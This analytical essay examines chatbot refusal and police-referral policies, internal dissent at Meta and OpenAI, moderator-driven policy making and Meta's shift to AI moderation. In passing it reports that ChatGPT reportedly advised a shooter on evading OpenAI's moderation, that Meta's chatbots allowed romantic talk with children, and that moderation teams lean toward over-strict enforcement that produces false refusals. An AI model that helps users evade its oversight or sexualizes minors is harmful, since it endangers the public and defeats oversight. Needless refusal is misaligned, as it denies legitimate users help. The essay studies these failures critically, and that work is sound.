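OpenAI's criteria governed when staff should tell the police about a user, not what ChatGPT should write, so a policy writer shouldn't copy them into a refusal policy. A mistaken referral can send police to an innocent person's home, so a company needs fairly strong evidence before making one. A model can act on weaker evidence, because it can ask what is wrong, try to calm the user or suggest a local helpline. O'Leary made one commitment on referrals and a separate one to improve answers of this kind.

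But the weakness in the old criteria can affect both kinds of rule. If a refusal policy told a model to stop discussing an attack only when the user had given a target, a weapon and a date, the model would keep helping anyone who withheld one of them. A list of weighted factors, like the one for romance fraud, would let the model respond to a worrying conversation in which no single fact is decisive.

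The lawsuits also concern ChatGPT's answers. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI also said that the shooter complained about newer, more cautious answers, threatened to switch to another company's model, and then used ChatGPT over 90% less. But the magazine Mother Jones found that ChatGPT had given the shooter advice on avoiding OpenAI's moderation. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively, much as Meta accused Torrez.

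A count of refusals doesn't show whether the refusal policy worked, because one harmful answer can matter more than hundreds of refusals. But a long series of refusals is a warning sign. Like the changed profession in the romance-fraud case, it may be visible only across several conversations, so the rule for noticing it belongs in the classifier policy or the enforcement guidelines. If a reviewer notices such a series and thinks the account is dangerous, the company should also ask the people who write the refusal policy to review the model's responses.

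### When executives are right to overrule staff

Reviewers can recognize danger correctly and still recommend the wrong policy. Soon after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* against requiring AI companies to report more of their users. People write private things to chatbots, and a company that must report suspicious messages has to monitor everyone more closely. Geist added that the same duty could spread to email, text messages and documents stored online. If the standard for reporting is too low, police could investigate users over things they only wrote.

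The number of people this would affect depends on how rare attackers are. Suppose reviewers examine 5,000 accounts in a year for talk of violence, and five of the owners later attack someone. Under a looser rule, reviewers might refer 1,000 of the accounts to the police, including those of four of the five attackers. The police would then have to find those four among 996 people who were never going to hurt anyone.

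The New Mexico trial produced evidence of what happens when police receive too many poor reports. US technology companies report suspected child sexual exploitation to a national center, which passes the reports to police as "CyberTips". Jonathan Talley, who commands the state's unit for internet crimes against children, testified that most of Meta's reports were "junk tips". His officers needed a warrant to open about 75% of them, because nobody at Meta had reviewed them.

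Biedscheid responded by ordering Meta to have a person review every report of new child abuse images involving New Mexico users before sending it. Fear of over-reporting is therefore a reason to use reviewers' judgment more carefully, but it doesn't by itself justify ignoring a reviewer who has read a conversation and thinks it is dangerous.

Executives also have duties that reviewers don't, such as obeying privacy laws in many countries and treating similar users alike. A reviewer may know more than anyone about one account but nothing about how a new rule would affect the other 4,999. Executives may also have to protect users' freedom when safety staff want more restrictions. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted "choice and non-censorship," which is a reasonable position on adults' conversations with chatbots. It doesn't justify romantic conversations with children, which Meta itself says it should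 never have allowed.

Hindsight makes it hard to judge these decisions fairly. If executives reject 200 warnings and one comes true, the public will hear about that one. Geist accepts that reporting the account would have been better in hindsight, but argues that people should judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. That is fair to the employees who had to decide in June 2025. But a company can follow a bad rule, so someone also has to check whether the rule was reasonable given what the company knew then.

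Before settling a disagreement, an executive should find out whether it is about facts or priorities. Clegg's worry about how teenagers would use the companions was a prediction that Meta could have tested with surveys or a small trial among adults before giving teenagers access. Reviewers usually have useful evidence on factual questions like this. An executive has better grounds for overruling them on priorities, such as whether a gain in safety justifies a loss of privacy.

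### Recording an objection and answering it

Meta's safety staff put their objections in writing, but the public knows about them only because a state sued. The messages contain little about leadership's reasons for its decision. An employee who hears only that the chief executive made the decision can't tell whether he considered the objection and rejected it or never heard it.

A useful record would include the exact rule in dispute, the cases behind the objection, the decision, the reason for it, and the evidence that would change it. In the invented romance-fraud case, reviewers might want the model to question any user who claims different professions in messages to two people. An executive might refuse because the question would insult too many honest users, and estimate that one in 50 people who ask for help with dating messages would see it. Staff could then test the rule on a random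 sample of those conversations. If only one in 2,000 people would see the question, the executive should reconsider.

These records would also help a company find out how often its staff are right. If it records every objection, including those that proved unfounded, it can compare them with later events and partly correct for hindsight. It might learn, for example, that its investigators are usually right about fraud but overestimate threats of violence.

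Executives have reason to resist keeping a complete record of these disagreements, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use a written warning against the company. Lawyers may advise staff to raise concerns only by phone. But Meta's staff wrote theirs in scattered messages, which others can now quote without the company's reasons. A complete record would make it easier for Meta to show that Torrez quoted selectively, if he did. It could also make the company look worse, so executives are unlikely to keep one unless someone with authority over them requires it.

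Recording an objection does little for the person who raised it if nobody replies. Biedscheid's order contains a rule that companies could adapt. It requires Meta to discuss its CyberTips with the national center that receives them. If the center makes a reasonable request, Meta has 45 days to change the reports or explain in writing, to both the center and the state, why it can't. Meta can still refuse, but it has to give its reason to someone outside the company who understands the subject.

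The same rule, applied to moderators, would require the policy team to either change a disputed passage or explain why it won't. The explanation should go to everyone who raised the problem, including contractors, and to at least one person outside the team. If 60 moderators object to the same definition, the team can write one reply to all of them. Moderators may point out a flaw in the team's reasoning, and even a reply that rejects their proposal can help them apply the passage as its writers intended.

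Policy staff could still satisfy the requirement with empty phrases about balancing competing interests. An auditor could check whether the reply addresses the specific cases in the objection. The deadline is also far too long for an account that may belong to someone planning an attack. Urgent cases need an answer within hours from someone on duty, and the company can review the rule afterward. There is no evidence yet that the 45-day rule works even for CyberTips, since the order was issued only in August and Meta has said it will appeal.

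### Naming the person who decides

Many people approved Meta's standards, but the company has not publicly named anyone who was responsible for the passages about children. When legal, policy, engineering and ethics staff all approve a long document, each group can assume that another has checked the difficult parts. If one named person had been responsible for each section, that person would have had to read its examples, and staff who disagreed would have known whom to persuade.

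The plaintiffs and OpenAI disagree about who made the decision. If the file on the June account named one person as the decision-maker and included that person's reason, the court could settle the question quickly. Reviewers could also tell whether a colleague had applied the rule or an executive had made an exception to it.

Whoever settles the disagreement should not be someone who would be embarrassed if the problem became public. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of leaving the decision to the people in charge of its public image, which Kwon denies. A company could avoid this suspicion by stating in advance that communications staff may comment on a referral or a refusal rule but may not make the decision.

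Naming one person to decide may also lead that person to report almost everyone. If an attack follows, people will know who failed to report it, but few will ever hear about a needless police visit. Similarly, a manager in charge of a refusal policy may approve every new restriction because nobody gets blamed for a false refusal. The company should therefore judge the person on both kinds of mistake and count the innocent people reported or refused as carefully as the dangerous ones missed.

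### Review from outside the company

All of these procedures can fail if the executives who run them also judge whether they work. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining AI companies' safety systems are "the same people who make money from it". Marple wants regulators with independent authority over the companies.

New Mexico asked for something similar. *Meta's threat to quit New Mexico* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the state wanted the court to appoint a child safety monitor for at least five years, at Meta's expense. The monitor could have investigated Meta's internal systems, published regular reports and received confidential reports from employees. An employee like Sinha could then have taken an objection to someone outside the company without going to a journalist.

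Biedscheid refused to appoint the monitor the state had proposed. He compared Meta to a factory and said that a monitor would normally measure known pollutants against fixed limits. The state's monitor would also have chosen what to measure and how much was acceptable, and might even have told the factory what to make. Instead, the judge set requirements he considered objective, told Meta to report on them twice a year, and left open appointing a monitor for a particular requirement if disputes about it kept coming back to court. His order does not replace the confidential channel for employees.

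His reasoning suggests giving an outside reviewer of internal dissent a narrow task. A reviewer asked whether a chatbot policy is "safe" would soon be making the policy. The reviewer could instead check whether the company recorded each objection, replied on time, addressed the evidence and did what it had agreed to do. The last check matters because the Wall Street Journal found sexualized underage characters among Meta's chatbots after Zuckerberg had reportedly opposed them. A reviewer with access to the chatbots could have tested for such characters in an afternoon.

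Outside reviewers would need to see private conversations to judge some disputes. A company could limit what they see by removing names and showing them only the cases staff disagreed about. The reviewers would also usually arrive too late to prevent an urgent mistake, though they could find out whether staff had made the same mistake before.

Geist's proposal requires less access. He wants AI companies to publish their standards for reporting users and, once a year, the total number of reports they make to the authorities. A company could publish similar figures for internal objections: how many objections staff and contractors raised, how many led to a change, and how long replies took. A company that rejected all 300 objections in a year would need to explain why. But managers could improve the totals by accepting trivial objections and rejecting serious ones, so someone independent would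 still have to read a sample of those rejected.

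## Keeping moderators' knowledge flowing as human review shrinks

Outside reviewers can check how a company answers its staff's objections, but moderators can only object to problems they see. AI now reviews much of the material that moderators at Meta and TikTok used to read. The moderators who remain need a regular way to pass on what they learn, because a policy based on one round of interviews soon goes out of date.

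### Why one round of interviews is not enough

In the romance-fraud case, the reviewer became suspicious when a user wanted a lasting excuse to avoid video calls. Fraudsters who can use software to change their face during a live call no longer need that excuse. As more fraudsters use such software, most people who still ask for an excuse will be shy or have a bad connection. A policy that treats the request as a warning sign will then mostly affect harmless users, even though the reviewer's explanation was correct when she gave it.

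Products change too. A policy written for a model that sees one conversation at a time may need revising once the model has memory. A new model may also interpret the old wording differently, or recognize the scam without the policy's help.

A company should therefore rerun its test cases and interview reviewers again after each of these changes. It should ask which signs they have stopped relying on and which new ones they have noticed. Reviewers may not think to mention a tactic that has disappeared, and the policy can then keep a rule against it for years.

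### How FanBase involved its moderators

*We Care About the Internet; We Care About Everything* (Roberts, Wood and Eadon, 2023) describes a company where moderators helped make policy as part of their ordinary work. The company, which the researchers call FanBase, was a mid-size platform with millions of chat rooms and an in-house trust and safety team of about 40 people. The researchers interviewed 19 of them over one week in fall 2020.

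New moderators, called analysts, trained for 60 days. After six months they became specialists, chose a subject and began a research project on it. More senior staff could form squads for subjects such as extremism, child sexual exploitation, cybercrime and self-harm. The policy team was one of these squads, and at least one of its members, Loren Smith, had been an analyst. Smith said engineers could watch moderators work as often as they liked but would not understand the issues in the same way as people who did the work every day.

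FanBase expected its moderators to handle 500 reports a week. In a 40-hour week, that allows about five minutes per report, far longer than the Indian moderators in Chatterjee's study had. FanBase's moderators could also open an "admin mode" that showed the context of a reported message, so they had the time and information to notice more than the rule required.

It was normal for moderators to ask the whole team for help in a chat room or go to a manager's office hours. Before deleting a very large chat room, they got a colleague to agree in a second-opinion channel. A policy writer who reads such a channel can see which cases moderators find difficult without interviewing anyone.

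The team's debate about election misinformation shows how its moderators could influence policy. In 2020, moderators noticed more false claims from the "Stop the Steal" campaign in right-wing chat rooms. They discussed whether to act against the people spreading the claims, the rooms that allowed them, or both. Adrian Williams, an analyst, thought the team was being too lenient because its mostly left-leaning members were trying too hard not to seem biased. The team also considered whether its members' politics were making them overreact.

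The debate lasted an hour or two, and Williams did not think it reached a real conclusion. The team ended up warning some of the users. But Roberts and colleagues say the debate grew into a first attempt at a company-wide policy on misinformation. Moderators of all experience levels took part, although a few managers could have had an easier discussion among themselves. The moderators had at least identified that the policy would have to address whether a chat room is responsible for what its members post.

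This way of working became harder as the company grew. During the pandemic, the team expanded from 23 people to about 40. Amir Bahar, who had joined when it had about 13, remembered that ten people could sit in a circle and agree on something within 20 minutes without writing it down. With 40 people, some missed what others had agreed. FanBase set up a formal policy team, partly to make its internal processes more consistent.

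Moderators' influence didn't guarantee a balanced policy either. A few years earlier, far-right extremists had used FanBase to plan a violent attack, and staff still judged new cases with that attack in mind. Bahar thought it better to enforce the rules a little too strictly than to have someone die and FanBase appear in the newspaper. A team that reasons this way about a chatbot could easily accept too many false refusals.

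The study covers one company at one moment. The researchers note that FanBase's team was entirely US-based, which left gaps in its knowledge of other languages and communities. Ten of the 19 people interviewed had worked there for seven months or less. FanBase's head of policy put the team's average salary at $90,000, far above what most outsourcing companies pay. The researchers did not measure whether FanBase's rules were better than other platforms'. The study shows that moderators can help make policy while doing their usual work, but not how well this would work with thousands of contractors.

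### A standing arrangement for moderators and policy writers

FanBase resembled what TSPA's *Policy Models* calls an "artisanal" approach, a term it takes from the researcher Robyn Caplan. In this approach, a small team decides cases individually and often also writes the rules. In an "industrial" approach, a large workforce applies detailed rules from a separate policy team.

Large companies can use both. According to TSPA, many teams use a simple rule to find possible threats of violence, then a slower, more detailed review to judge whether a threat is credible. An AI developer could do the same, with automated systems that flag conversations and a small group of reviewers who have time to study the difficult ones. The group would need four things to keep the model's behavior policy current.

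TSPA describes weekly edge-case meetings in which moderators and policy staff discuss content that the existing rules handled badly, to clarify the policy. An AI company should hold similar meetings with someone who writes the refusal policy, and put at least one false refusal on every agenda. Otherwise the discussion will mostly be about dangerous users, because those are the cases reviewers see. If an outsourcing company does the reviewing, each site can send a moderator, with the client paying for their time.

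Moderators could rotate between review and policy work, for example by spending three months on the policy team and then returning to reviewing. Promoting them permanently helps less, because after a year away from the queue, their knowledge of scams is a year out of date. Policy writers should also review cases for a few days each month. Participants in Blackwell's workshops said people leave these jobs often, so each person should overlap with their replacement for a few weeks.

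**A change log.** A log would at least have given a written reason to the MegaTech moderator who kept objecting to the rule on blackface. In the romance-fraud example, an entry might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | March 3. Three reviewers saw users ask how to explain a failed background check to someone they had met online. |
| Decision | March 10. Accepted in part. |
| Change | New factor in the refusal policy, but not enough by itself for a refusal. |
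| Reason | Honest people can fail these checks because of a common name or an old conviction. |
| Start dates | Classifier: March 12. Model's instructions: March 17. Training: next model. |
| Next review | June 10. |

The start dates matter because some of these changes take much longer than others. A reviewer who sees the model make the same mistake on March 14 can tell from the log that the change has not reached the model yet. Without those dates, the reviewer might conclude that nobody had listened and stop reporting problems.

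**A fast route for new patterns.** Some reports can't wait for a weekly meeting. A policy writer on duty could have the authority to add a temporary classifier rule when two reviewers separately report the same new tactic, or when one reports an immediate danger to a child. If the rule only sends conversations to human review, a mistake does little harm to users. A rule that makes the model refuse should first pass a quick test on harmless conversations that look similar. Temporary rules should expire after perhaps two weeks unless the edge-case meeting renews them, or outdated rules will accumulate in the policy.

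### Meta's replacement of reviewers

All of this depends on having human reviewers. In March, Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would rely less on outside vendors to enforce its rules. AI would take over repetitive reviews of graphic content and areas such as drug sales and scams, where abusers constantly change their tactics. People would still make the highest-risk decisions, including whether to reinstate disabled accounts on appeal and when to report to the police.

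Meta then sped up its shift to AI review. *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarizes a June Financial Times report that AI was handling half of Meta's content review tasks and that the company aimed to raise this to 90% by the end of the year. The headline refers to staff, but the figures are for tasks. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* adds that the 90% target applies to certain types of content and that contractors would lose their jobs first. The Financial Times's sources said Meta mainly wanted to help pay for its AI investments, which Meta denies.

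Meta has evidence that AI can detect abuse its reviewers miss. Meta said that in early tests, its new systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. They also found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. In one case, a system prevented an account takeover by connecting a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile. Each sign looked harmless alone, much like the separate conversations in the romance-fraud case.

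AI may also help in languages that Meta used to cover poorly. The company says the new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. During the Tigray war, some moderators had to review content in languages they didn't know. Moderators in that position have little knowledge to contribute, and a model could easily do better.

Meta's most general figures are that its AI systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people when enforcing its rules, and find 10% more violations. These are averages from the company's own tests, and an average can hide worse results for some users. Suppose that reviewers are wrong in 10% of their decisions in every language. The AI makes 90% of its decisions in widely used languages, where it is wrong 8% of the time, and 10% in less common languages, where it is wrong 15% of the time. Its overall error rate is

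0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%,

which is 13% lower than the reviewers' rate. Yet users of the less common languages would see 50% more mistakes than before.

It also matters what Meta counts as a "mistake", since it may be counting only departures from its written rules. The co-chairs of the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, asked Meta to publish test results showing how its models perform in different cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). They also warned that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humor and coded language. The board has since begun research on guidance for the whole industry, according to its *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026).

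### What Meta's staff describe

In November 2026, Meta employees told the Guardian that the AI systems often misunderstood nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed legitimate posts. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's report, says layoffs had cut some moderation teams by half or two-thirds. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) says some teams were cut by a third or half.

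One employee repeatedly tried to contact teams about a problem, then learned that Meta had disbanded them. A moderator at Cognizant could at least put a question in a spreadsheet, even if nobody answered it. When a whole team disappears, a remaining employee who recognizes a new kind of abuse may have nobody to report it to.

These accounts come from anonymous employees, who may have seen only the parts of the system that were failing. The group Repro Uncensored counted 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, but the increase may be due to more people reporting takedowns to the group. Meta denies its enforcement is politically biased and says users can appeal. The employees could be right about difficult cases even if Meta is right about its enforcement on average, since difficult cases are a small share of the total.

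The company may also run short of human judgments. Its models learned partly from reviewers' past decisions, and RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) points out that Meta loses this resource as it gives up human moderation. The old decisions remain useful for kinds of abuse that don't change, but they can't include next year's slang, so the company will still need people to make new ones.

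In August 2025, the BBC reported that TikTok had also put hundreds of UK jobs at risk, including those of content moderators, as it moved work to other European offices and outside companies and used more AI. Moving the work preserves some human review, but the experienced moderators who lose their jobs take what they know with them.

### The argument against policy-as-prompt

A July 2026 workshop paper, *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argues that having a language model apply a written policy directly removes both expertise and accountability.

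The argument about expertise starts with centralized platforms, where specialists draft a policy, then moderators and subject experts help test and adjust it. With policy-as-prompt, all of that discussion has to fit into one text written for a machine, and the company works to make the rules clear to the model instead of to the people who are subject to them. Communities that moderate themselves have more to lose. Volunteers who no longer apply the rules stop learning where the rules fail, so they have less to contribute when the community revises them. A community might also reword its rules to suit the model, a risk that Palla and colleagues raised for companies.

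The paper argues that people should be able to contest moderation decisions and that a model can't take responsibility for the ones it makes. It concludes that models should only assist people who are making decisions.

The paper reports no experiment, and its arguments vary in strength. A company would probably lose expertise if it wrote a prompt once and dismissed its moderators, but it could instead draft the prompt with moderators and revise it at a weekly meeting. The accountability argument applies less to outsourced moderation, because Cognizant's moderators couldn't change Facebook's rules or explain them to users either. Facebook was responsible for their decisions and would be equally responsible for a model's.

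The more serious loss is the people who notice that a rule gives a bad result as they apply it. A developer can partly make up for this by instructing the model to flag cases where the policy seems to defeat its own purpose. Current models can do this well when the problem is visible in the text, but they can't flag problems they don't detect, and the flags are useful only if someone reads them.

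### What could replace frontline observation

AI developers have never had as many reviewers as the large social media platforms, so they already depend on other methods to discover new kinds of abuse. Four of these could partly replace moderators' observations.

In *automated clustering*, a language model summarizes each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and a model names each group. Anthropic's Clio, which the company described in 2024, works roughly like this. The method covers far more conversations than people could read. Without reading anyone's private messages, an analyst can see, for example, that questions about failed background checks have tripled in a month.

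But these groups depend on what the conversations appear to be about. The romance-fraud user's requests would probably be grouped with thousands of ordinary requests for dating advice. Software could compare conversations from the same account, but somebody first has to know to look for a changing profession. A tool that hides very small groups to protect privacy will also hide a new tactic until more people use it.

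*Threat-intelligence reports* can describe a tactic before anyone tries it on the company's own model, and they can connect accounts that look unrelated. But the investigators who write them concentrate on organized and severe abuse, so they may overlook a jealous husband who asks a chatbot how to read his wife's messages. They also have little reason to look for false refusals.

Appeals are better at revealing false refusals and wrongful bans than missed abuse, because the people affected describe what the company got wrong. Abusers don't appeal when the system misses them, and their victims may never know that a chatbot was involved. Most chatbot users can't formally appeal a refusal, so they rephrase the question or leave.

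This creates a problem for a company that keeps human reviewers mainly to handle appeals, which are among the decisions Meta has reserved for people. Those reviewers will see many posts that the AI removed and few that it wrongly left up. If the company trains its next model on their decisions, the model will learn to avoid removing too much but will learn much less about the abuse that the AI missed.

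*Small expert samples* keep some direct human observation. A few experienced reviewers read a random selection of conversations, including ones that no classifier flagged. This is a good way to find common mistakes and to estimate how often the model refuses legitimate requests. It is a poor way to find something rare. If a new scam appears in one conversation in 10,000, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes it is

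1 − 0.9999^1,000 ≈ 9.5%.

For a 95% chance, the reviewers would need to review about 30,000 conversations. At FanBase's pace of 500 reports a week, that would take one person 60 weeks.

The reviewers can do much better if another method narrows their search. If an investigator's report leads them to a group of conversations in which one in 100 involves the scam, they need to read only about 300 for the same 95% chance, which takes three days. They should still spend part of their time on a random sample, because a search guided by known signs will miss abuse that has none of them.

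Even with the best sample, reviewers can miss things they lack the background to recognize. A reviewer who doesn't speak Tigrinya, for example, could miss a coded threat in that language. A company with a small expert team needs to bring in people from different communities for short periods, and to reconsider whom it brings in as the model gains users in new places. The team also needs to review enough ordinary conversations to keep its sense of what is normal.

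### The gain from sparing people traumatic work

Replacing reviewers reduces people's exposure to traumatic material, a large benefit that accuracy figures don't measure. Even at FanBase, which offered unlimited sick days, moderators wanted more help with trauma. A previous moderation job had affected Tom Morland, a senior specialist, so badly that certain scenes of violence against women in PG-13 films had become unwatchable. Aswad and colleagues count sparing reviewers from the most harmful material among the possible benefits of Meta's plan.

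The people who have already done this work may not benefit much. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) observes that many of those who helped train AI models, and were often harmed by doing so, now seem likely to lose their jobs. They would lose their income while still living with the psychological harm. A company that saves money by using their past decisions could reasonably pay for their treatment and offer some of them work on policy or testing.

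How much knowledge a company loses depends on which reviews it automates. Miles Pham, a FanBase analyst, said that recognizing gore took less than two seconds. Looking at another thousand such images probably teaches a moderator little that a policy writer could use, so automating those reviews prevents a lot of harm and loses little knowledge. Scams and coded language are usually less graphic, and they keep changing, so reviewers keep learning from them. Meta plans to automate both kinds of review, although the case for keeping people is much stronger for scams and coded language.

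Child grooming is harder to place because it is distressing and constantly changing. A company probably still needs some people to study it, but can let them choose the work, limit their hours and give them written summaries instead of images where possible. FanBase's moderators could already opt out of certain types of content.

Automation can also make the remaining jobs worse. Suppose that 5 of every 100 items in a queue are disturbing, and that AI handles 90 of the harmless ones. Half of the 10 items left are disturbing. A reviewer who still handles 100 items a day would see 50 disturbing ones instead of 5, so the company would have to cut the daily target to 10 items to keep the reviewer's exposure the same.
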